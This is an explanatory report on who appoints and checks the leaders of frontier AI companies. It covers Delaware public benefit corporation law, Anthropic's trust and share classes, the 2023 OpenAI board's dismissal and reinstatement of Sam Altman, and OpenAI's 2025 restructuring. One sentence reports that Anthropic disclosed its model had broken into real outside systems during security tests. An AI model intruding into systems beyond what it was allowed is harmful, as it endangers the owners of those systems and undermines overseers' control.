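# Who chooses and who checks the leaders of frontier AI companies as they grow

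## Who governs a company, and how fast AI developers have grown

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started as AI laboratories. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX develop theirs inside larger businesses. Founders still lead most of these companies, and they decide which models to train, how long to test them and when to release them.

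Company law's basic check on the leaders of frontier AI companies is the board of directors, which legally oversees a company and can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body to hold the company to its stated mission, a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Employees, outside evaluators and state legislatures also have some power. These checks amount to accountability only if someone other than the decision-maker can learn what that person did, demand reasons, and impose a consequence such as removal or a halt. Both companies designed much of their governance structure when they were far smaller, and it is an open question whether it still works at their present size.

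### Stockholders, directors and the chief executive

Owning shares in a company doesn't give its stockholders, who may be people or funds, the right to run it. They elect the board of directors, usually once a year, and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter (its founding document, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware). Each share usually carries one vote. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the biggest decisions. The chief executive hires the staff and decides nearly everything else. Directors mostly have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year, so much of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive they supervise.

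One person can hold several roles in this chain. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of what a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as both chief executive and director. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Founders are often large stockholders as well, and some hold dual-class shares, which give them more voting power than their financial stake alone would.

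Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Judges seldom second-guess a board that has done both, even if the decision turns out badly. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. The lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the ultimate purpose of a board's decisions in an ordinary Delaware corporation is value for stockholders.

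Courts can enforce that purpose. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, gives the example of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Its founders wanted to keep the site much as it was, but eBay, a minority stockholder, wanted to make more money from it. The founders adopted a "poison pill", which dilutes the holding of any investor who buys past a set limit. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes inside Delaware companies, struck down the pill because directors of a for-profit company may not protect a culture at their stockholders' expense. A founder who believes that AI could do great harm, and who might one day want to give up revenue for safety, therefore has a reason to look for another legal form.

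### Four powers over a company's leaders

It helps to separate four powers: choosing leaders, removing them, vetoing a single decision, and obtaining information. Different people often hold them.

A group can choose a company's leaders directly, as a board does when it appoints a chief executive, or indirectly, as stockholders do when they elect the board. Whoever chooses a leader can usually remove them too, but a charter can separate the two powers or allow removal only on certain grounds. A veto leaves the leaders in office but blocks a particular action, such as selling the company or releasing a model. Variant distinguishes a right to block from a right to be consulted, since a board can hear an objection and go ahead anyway. How secure a veto is also depends on which document grants it. A board can rewrite a policy or a side letter on its own, but if the veto belongs to a separate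 class of shares under the charter, Delaware law forbids the company to amend it away without that class's consent.

The other three powers are of little use without information, though information alone stops nothing. For example, a director who never hears that a model failed a safety test has no reason to vote against releasing it.

At Anthropic, a group can hold one power over the company without holding the others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elects and can remove most of the company's directors through a special share called Class T. According to Anthropic, that share has no vote on other stockholder matters, on which a different share, Class F, gives the co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote. Variant adds that the trustees appear to have no right to block a model release. Trustees who objected to a release could replace directors, and the new directors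 could replace the chief executive, but customers might already have the model by then. Members of the public who bought ordinary shares in November 2026 cannot outvote the founders, but they received detailed information about the company in a prospectus of more than 300 pages. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed there that its model had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

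### The public benefit corporation

Since 2013, Delaware has let companies address the Craigslist problem by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit it will promote. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit company became one in October 2025.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the company's charter. The statute assigns no weights to the three. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A director's decision involving this balance satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary,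 sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not alone make a director "interested" for this purpose, unless it would in an ordinary corporation.

Under Section 367, only stockholders who individually or together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares may sue to enforce the balance. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

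Under this rule, the stake a plaintiff needs becomes more valuable as a private company grows, but a $2 million stake is enough once the company is listed. In a start-up worth $50 million, a 2 percent stake is worth $1 million. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Garfinkle 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*), and 2 percent of that is about $19 billion, so only very large investors could have met the threshold. After Anthropic listed at $83 a share (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), a plaintiff needed about 24,100 shares at that price, which a moderately rich individual can own. OpenAI is still private. If its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion is right (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), a plaintiff there would need a stake worth roughly $25 billion.

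The affected public cannot sue. The statute limits enforcement suits to stockholders. It also provides that a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects that person's interests, so a court would have no breach to find. A legislature might want this because, if a company's stated purpose is the good of humanity, letting every beneficiary sue would make everyone alive a possible plaintiff. Still, the people the mission is meant to benefit depend on investors to enforce it.

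They also have no right to the progress report. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts, and an assessment of how well it did. The company's charter or bylaws may require publication or outside certification, but the statute requires neither. Variant, citing earlier studies, says PBCs comply inconsistently even with the reporting requirement.

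No Delaware court had ruled on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. A private PBC that needed money had turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on the board. A special committee of independent directors negotiated a deal that gave the investors convertible debt, which would raise their ownership from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent once converted into shares. Other stockholders sued the committee. Directors selling control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Cook held that PBC directors cannot have that as their sole aim, because they must balance all three interests. He then applied the statute's protection for informed, disinterested decisions and dismissed the claims. The plaintiffs had mainly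 argued that the committee did not search properly for a better price, and they had not challenged its balancing as a whole.

Simmerman and colleagues conclude that a disinterested and informed PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advises companies and is named on the cover of Anthropic's filing, so one would expect them to welcome the result, but their reading follows closely from the words of the statute. The dispute was also about money, and nobody asked the court to make a company keep to its mission. According to Variant, no court has yet done so in the roughly fifteen years since the first American PBC statute. Variant adds that even a successful plaintiff could win only an order to change course, not damages.

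Stockholders can also drop PBC status by a simple majority unless the charter requires a larger vote. Variant cites a 2024 study by the legal scholar Jens Dammann of all nineteen PBCs then trading on US markets, which found that only four required a larger vote to weaken their stated mission, though most of the others required one to change other parts of their charters. Musk's AI company xAI became a PBC in Nevada in 2023 and gave up the status by May 2024. Variant is arguing for stronger structures, which it says it finds harder to finance as an investor, but its account of the PBC form's weakness is similar to that of the company lawyers.

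So the PBC form allows directors to favour the mission but does little to require it. A board faces little legal risk from stockholders whether it delays a model for safety reasons or releases it early after an informed discussion. The decision will depend mostly on who the directors are, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

### Growth from 2021 to late 2026

Private companies in the United States do not generally have to publish accounts, so the early record is limited mostly to what the companies or their investors chose to announce. Anthropic's listing changed that, and its revenue for 2026 and latest headcount come from its filing and listing website. The 2025 revenue comes from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Reuters account of a draft prospectus. According to that account, revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies a little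 under $0.4 billion for 2024. Anthropic (2025) announced the September 2025 valuation when it raised money. The least reliable figures are the headcounts for 2022 to 2024 and the March 2025 valuation. The headcounts come from Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, and the 2022 headcount is calculated from a growth rate it gives. The March valuation comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a vendor's page that restates an Anthropic announcement.

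OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026. It is likely to list in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which summarizes CNBC reporting. Until then, its figures come from company statements and press reports. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the revenue figures for 2024 and 2025, which are reported in *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The same article includes Bloomberg's estimate for August 2026. The February 2026 valuation is from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and the latest revenue figures are from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

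Valuations and annualised revenue need to be read with care. A private company's valuation is based on applying the price investors paid for its newest shares to all of its shares. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so it exceeds actual revenue while sales are rising. Anthropic reported annualised revenue above $5 billion in August 2025, but took in less than that over the whole year.

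| Date | Company | Valuation | Revenue | Headcount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 (founded) | Anthropic | – | – | – | Garfinkle |
| 2022 | Anthropic | – | – | about 190 | Contrary Research |
| Early 2024 | Anthropic | – | – | about 300 | Contrary Research |
| 2024 | Anthropic | – | about $0.4bn for the year | 950 (November) | Dina; Contrary Research |
| 2024 | OpenAI | – | $6bn annualised | – | 智东西 |
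| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5bn | – | – | AllMind |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183bn | over $5bn annualised (August) | – | Anthropic |
| 2025 | Anthropic | – | nearly $4.6bn for the year | – | Dina |
| 2025 | OpenAI | – | over $20bn annualised | – | 智东西 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $840bn, including $110bn of new money | – | – | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965bn | $47bn annualised | – | Garfinkle |
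| January–June 2026 | Anthropic | – | $16.3bn for the half-year | – | Nolan |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | – | over $40bn annualised | – | 智东西 |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | – | $17.0bn for the quarter | 5,300 | Anthropic; Nolan |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | – | $10bn for the quarter | – | The Information |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.5tn | – | – | Oreskovic |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25tn | about $50bn annualised | – | Deutscher; EconoTimes |

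Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold in the twenty months to November 2026, while its staff grew between five and six times over roughly the same period. The money at stake in each decision has therefore grown much faster than the number of people inside the company who might notice a bad one. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, was flat between September and November 2026, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

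Growth also brings obligations that outlast any particular leader. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing infrastructure, Dina reported, and about 80 percent of that is spending it either cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use. It has repeatedly raised money from investors to pay for expansion, most recently in a stock offering that closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that buyers took 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $93.5 billion worth. A new board could quickly dismiss the chief executive, but the company would still owe the money and need customers and investors to help provide it.

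Most people care who controls these companies because of what their models can do. Valuation and revenue measure that only indirectly and imperfectly.

### What would count as falling behind

Accountability falls behind growth when a check that was adequate for a small company no longer works once the company is large. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that this has happened.

One sign is a rule from the company's early years that is still in force although growth has changed its effect. The 2 percent threshold is a mild case. It never changed, but at a private company valued near a trillion dollars, it came to exclude nearly everyone. Age alone is weak evidence, since many old rules work well. A change in who can use the rule, or in what it costs them, is stronger evidence. Empty seats are another sign. A five-seat body with only three members has less time and expertise, and each departure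 matters more. A vacancy of a few weeks is ordinary, but a long one is harder to excuse if the company makes large decisions during it.

Changes that a company makes to meet a financing deadline also deserve suspicion, because the people who guard its mission are negotiating under the threat of losing the money. This applies only if the funding depended on the changes, and it is not enough that both happened in the same month.

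The most telling evidence about a formal power comes from cases where someone used it and it failed. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned five days later although the formal rules had not changed. Such cases are still open to argument, because the failure may be due more to people using a sound power badly or for poor reasons than to a flaw in the power itself.

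The charge would be weaker if someone outside the leadership used a power over the leaders' objections and the result stood. Variant mentions that in 2002, when the trust that controls Hershey moved to sell the company and no stockholder vote stood in the way, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale. The charge would also be weaker if a company filled its vacant seats promptly, gave outsiders more access as its models became more capable, or strengthened its rules before investors or regulators forced it to. Anthropic's listing is a small example, since it brought a public prospectus and the lower threshold for lawsuits.

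An unused power to check a company's leaders is hard to assess, because outsiders can't tell whether the leaders behave well for fear of it or its holders don't dare to use it. In some companies, a founder has held a majority of the votes from the beginning. Such a company never had shareholders who could outvote its founder, so it has not outgrown that check, but the consequences of lacking it get larger every year.

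## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had more formal power over their chief executive than most boards do. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Investors in the subsidiary accepted a cap on their returns and could not vote on the board's members.

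The directors also did not owe those investors the highest possible return. Gad Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the for-profit arm was a limited liability company, a form whose founding agreement can easily change or remove managers' fiduciary duties. In its charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. A director could therefore put safety ahead of revenue without the legal risk that Craigslist's founders faced.

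The board's members chose their own successors. By November 2023 it had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

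The board had nine directors at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and the board did not fill their seats. The vacancies made it easier to dismiss Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until departures left a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with him. Sutskever and the three independent directors held four of the six remaining votes. The vacancies also meant that these four had no experienced colleague to tell them how the dismissal might go wrong.

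### Five days in November

The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to Field (2026) in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The document named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

The board announced the decision on Friday. Its statement (OpenAI, 2023) said it was removing Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job, but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman but said he would stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified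 that a director should have called him first.

Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had prepared for OpenAI to break up by finishing the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony. That weekend, the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said the idea was soon dropped because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also said the other directors supported the merger much more than he did. Toner disputes this, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she did not bring about the call either.

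OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that allowing this would be consistent with the mission. An OpenAI lawyer also pressed her to resign. She told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised, that the lawyer warned her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she stayed and the company collapsed. But the directors' duty was to the mission, and they and the executives disagreed about whether the mission required OpenAI to survive.

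On Sunday the board said publicly that it stood by its decision. By then Murati was working to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work.

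On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Field puts the final count at more than 750. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives over 700 out of about 770 employees, so more than nine in ten signed on either count.

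The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November and agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board (The Letter Two, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, 2024). Only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Altman returned as chief executive at once but did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

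### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and read more than 30,000 documents. They finished in March 2024. OpenAI published the committee's summary, which was a few paragraphs long, but not the report itself.

According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had believed they were solving a management problem and did not foresee destabilising the company. It criticised them for acting on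 a shortened timetable, without telling important stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board with the power to dismiss a chief executive for loss of confidence can do so even when his conduct does not require it. The review therefore didn't find the dismissal unlawful or made in bad faith. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors as Investigation Into His Ouster* (2024).

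The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It also elected three more directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The board existed because Altman had returned, and outsiders could not check its summary against the evidence until some of the same witnesses testified under oath in a lawsuit.

### What witnesses said under oath

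Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for allegedly abandoning the nonprofit mission. A jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Although the case was mostly about other issues, it produced the most detailed account so far of how the board decided to dismiss Altman.

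The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a second memo, about Brockman.

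Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did several of the allegations, some of which she had heard from others. For example, the memo said that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it or speak to several other people the memo named, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He later said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

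In recorded testimony, Murati said she was concerned that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She also said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the directors' own, which included Altman's resistance to oversight and manipulation of board processes. Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the dispute partly to misunderstandings (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

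This testimony complicates WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal wasn't about safety. Toner had also said in 2023 that it wasn't, and in 2024 she rejected speculation that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board (Fortune, 2024). But one of the things Altman allegedly misrepresented was a safety procedure. The directors may have thought no particular model was dangerous but still concluded that they couldn't rely on what he told them about safety. Losing that source of information is serious for part-time directors, even if every model so far has been harmless.

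None of the main witnesses is neutral. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying for his lawyers, which could have inclined him to be kind to its present leaders. This makes his confirmation of the memo's accusations more persuasive than his criticism of the old board, which he gave in response to questions from OpenAI's lawyer. He also told that lawyer that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board, after she published an article in October 2023 that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He had discussed the idea with Altman about a month before the dismissal, when some directors were also considering how to remove Altman.

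### Why a board with full legal power lost

Bad preparation is the explanation with the most direct evidence. WilmerHale described the missing steps, and Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear account of the directors' reasons and said it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors have a partial defence, because if Sutskever was right about how Altman would respond, warning him or consulting widely would have given him time to stop them.

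The directors' secrecy before the dismissal doesn't explain their silence afterwards. They had a 52-page memo but gave the staff only one vague sentence. They also relied on Murati to hold the company together without making sure she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" it and would not tell her own team that her complaints had helped cause it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but Murati's place at the top of the employees' letter supports Toner's account. Sutskever also misjudged the staff, whom he had expected not to feel strongly either way.

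Employees had a financial stake in the outcome. In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. If OpenAI had collapsed, the sale would have ended and the shares would have become nearly worthless. Weiss cites reports that some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero. An employee expecting a large sum within a few weeks would want Altman back even if they thought the board had a point.

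The sale gave employees a financial motive to sign the letter, but no witness testified to having signed for the money. The letter's signatories complained that the directors had jeopardised the company's work and mission and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. Sutskever, who held shares and signed, testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing them. The motives are hard to separate because employees would have lost their savings, colleagues and research together if the company had collapsed. The sale probably helps explain why nearly all of them signed, since it gave even people who were indifferent to Altman a reason to. It does less to explain why the first executives left within hours.

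OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, which by 2023 had committed $13 billion, built custom supercomputers for OpenAI and obtained a licence to its technology (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). Nadella wanted to reassure customers and keep OpenAI's team from going to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Nothing in his reported testimony suggests that he threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing, though that was the obvious way to use Microsoft's position.

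Microsoft made it easier for OpenAI's staff to leave. Their threat to quit would have been weak if they had nowhere to go, and very few employers own the computers needed to train frontier models. Microsoft had the computers, the money and a licence to use what OpenAI had already built, so nearly the whole staff could credibly threaten to move together. Microsoft also had some influence over the settlement. The jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed candidates for the new board, though that doesn't mean they chose its members.

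The last possibility is that the directors lost because they were wrong. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman's return. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) treats the episode as a case of mission guardians harming both investors and their own mission. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require removal also supports this explanation, as does the memo's use of second-hand evidence. But WilmerHale did not conclude that the directors' distrust was unfounded, and two senior executives have since supported much of it under oath.

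But whether the decision was right can't explain much about those five days, because the employees who rejected it had not seen the evidence. They would probably have reacted the same way to a sound decision explained as badly. Even if the directors were right about Altman, they were wrong about what would happen when they dismissed him, and a board has to judge both.

### Gad Weiss on informal control

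Weiss offers a more general explanation of why the legal position mattered so little. He distinguishes formal control of a startup, such as board seats and veto rights, from informal control, which comes from holding something the company cannot do without. Venture capital investors usually invest in several rounds, so a company that is running out of cash has to listen to them whatever its charter says. Large technology companies can supply computing power and data as well as money. Founders have expertise, a reputation and the loyalty of the people around them, so a founder's threat to leave can endanger a startup as much as an investor's refusal to provide money.

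Weiss uses a numerical example to show why even directors who care only about the public might give in to investors. A startup has a product of some value to society, and a safety feature would add 10 to that value. An investor who doesn't care about society threatens to cut off all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the startup refuses, it closes, and society gets 0.

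| Social value without the feature | Social value with it | Directors' choice if free | Directors' choice under threat | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with feature (15) | Release without feature (5) | 10 |

In the bottom row, the directors are neither greedy nor insincere, but they give in and release a less safe product because the alternative is worse. Only directors who would accept any loss to avoid a risk could ignore the threat, and Weiss thinks such directors would leave society worse off.

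OpenAI's directors faced a choice of this kind. They preferred the company under a new chief executive, but once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, they could choose only between the company under Altman and a company with hardly anyone in it. Sutskever's testimony fits the bottom row, since he said he changed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called it "a Hail Mary". Toner's remark to the executives fits the middle row, since it implies that no OpenAI could be better than the one on offer.

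The directors faced a harder choice than the one in Weiss's example, where a company that closes does no further harm and refusal is therefore worth zero. If OpenAI's staff had left, the same researchers would have continued the same work under Altman at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have dismissed him. A director who worried about what Altman might do with advanced AI could reasonably have thought this the worst outcome. The threat to leave therefore put pressure on the directors through their commitment to the mission, even though they had no shares to lose.

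Weiss's account fits less well in other respects. He writes most about investors' control over future funding, but that seems to have mattered less than the staff, whom he treats mainly as a source of founders' strength. Altman could not have forced his way back unless several hundred people had acted together within three days, and a better-prepared board might have persuaded some of them to wait. The directors' mistakes are therefore still part of the explanation, because this kind of informal power has to be organised before it has any effect. Employees can also use it against a chief executive, as some later dissenters at AI companies have tried to do.

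The directors' formal power still mattered, although Weiss notes that commentators often cite the episode as proof that stakeholders can make formal control nearly meaningless. Altman, Microsoft and 700 employees needed the directors' votes to reverse the dismissal, and nobody outside the board had the legal power to replace them. The settlement left D'Angelo in place and kept Altman off the board for more than three months, and an outside law firm examined the dispute.

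The nonprofit had the same legal authority over its chief executive as in 2019, when it created the for-profit subsidiary, but using that authority had become riskier. Of Microsoft's $13 billion investment, $10 billion arrived in 2023. Nobody had tried to dismiss Altman before then, so there is no earlier attempt to compare. But if the board had dismissed him when OpenAI was smaller, fewer employees would have had valuable shares to protect, and Microsoft would have had much less money at risk.

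## OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control after the 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit would have turned to charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but under the proposal no board with a primary duty to humanity would have had that power.

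A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors neglect its purpose, so the law gives that power to state attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over it. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta of California.

Opponents of the plan lobbied both offices, and Musk was already suing OpenAI. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by AI policy advocates, argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, which is different from building it. It concluded that giving up control would violate the directors' duty even if it helped the company build the technology sooner. Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate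 switch from nonprofit status*, credits EyesOnOpenAI with bringing California in. She belongs to the coalition, which includes more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, later acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states. Not For Private Gain still objected. The operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit arm had put the mission above everything else, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance it against other interests. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta about a petition against the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the company "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", and that many of the petition's arguments "collapse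 under a fair account of the facts".

In late October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, which took effect on 28 October. The critics had won part of their argument, since the PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. On other matters, the directors balance the mission against stockholders' returns, as they would at any PBC. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits.

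### Shares that carry value and shares that carry control

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business beneath it is OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the PBC. Microsoft had close to 27 percent, and employees and other investors had about 47 percent, according to the website of AI CERTs, a training company.

Those percentages determine who gets the money, but control comes from OpenAI's Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic uses the same label for shares without ordinary votes.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole", which leaves open whether other stockholders can remove them too.

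The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors. It also needs approval for charter changes that would particularly hurt the Class N holder. These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give it up.

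### What the attorneys general obtained

The two states' terms largely match. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) counted 20 concessions and checked OpenAI's compliance with them in September 2026. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so its findings that OpenAI had complied are more credible than its suspicions that OpenAI hadn't. The table gives the main terms and what was publicly known about each.

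| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security decisions | PBC directors consider only the mission | In the charter, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security" |
| Safety and Security Committee | It stays with the Foundation and can halt a release | Its chair has testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The committee's chair | Sits only on the Foundation's board, but attends all PBC board meetings | Zico Kolter holds the post |
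| Second separate director | One more Foundation director stays off the PBC's board, within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| Independent directors | They form a majority of the PBC's board, which judges their independence itself | Altman is the only employee, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
| Resources | The PBC supplies the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free | No dedicated oversight staff publicly known |
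| Public reporting | The PBC reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | First report due around the end of October |
| Notice to California | 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | No event known to have triggered it by September |

The yearly public report is more than Delaware's PBC statute requires.

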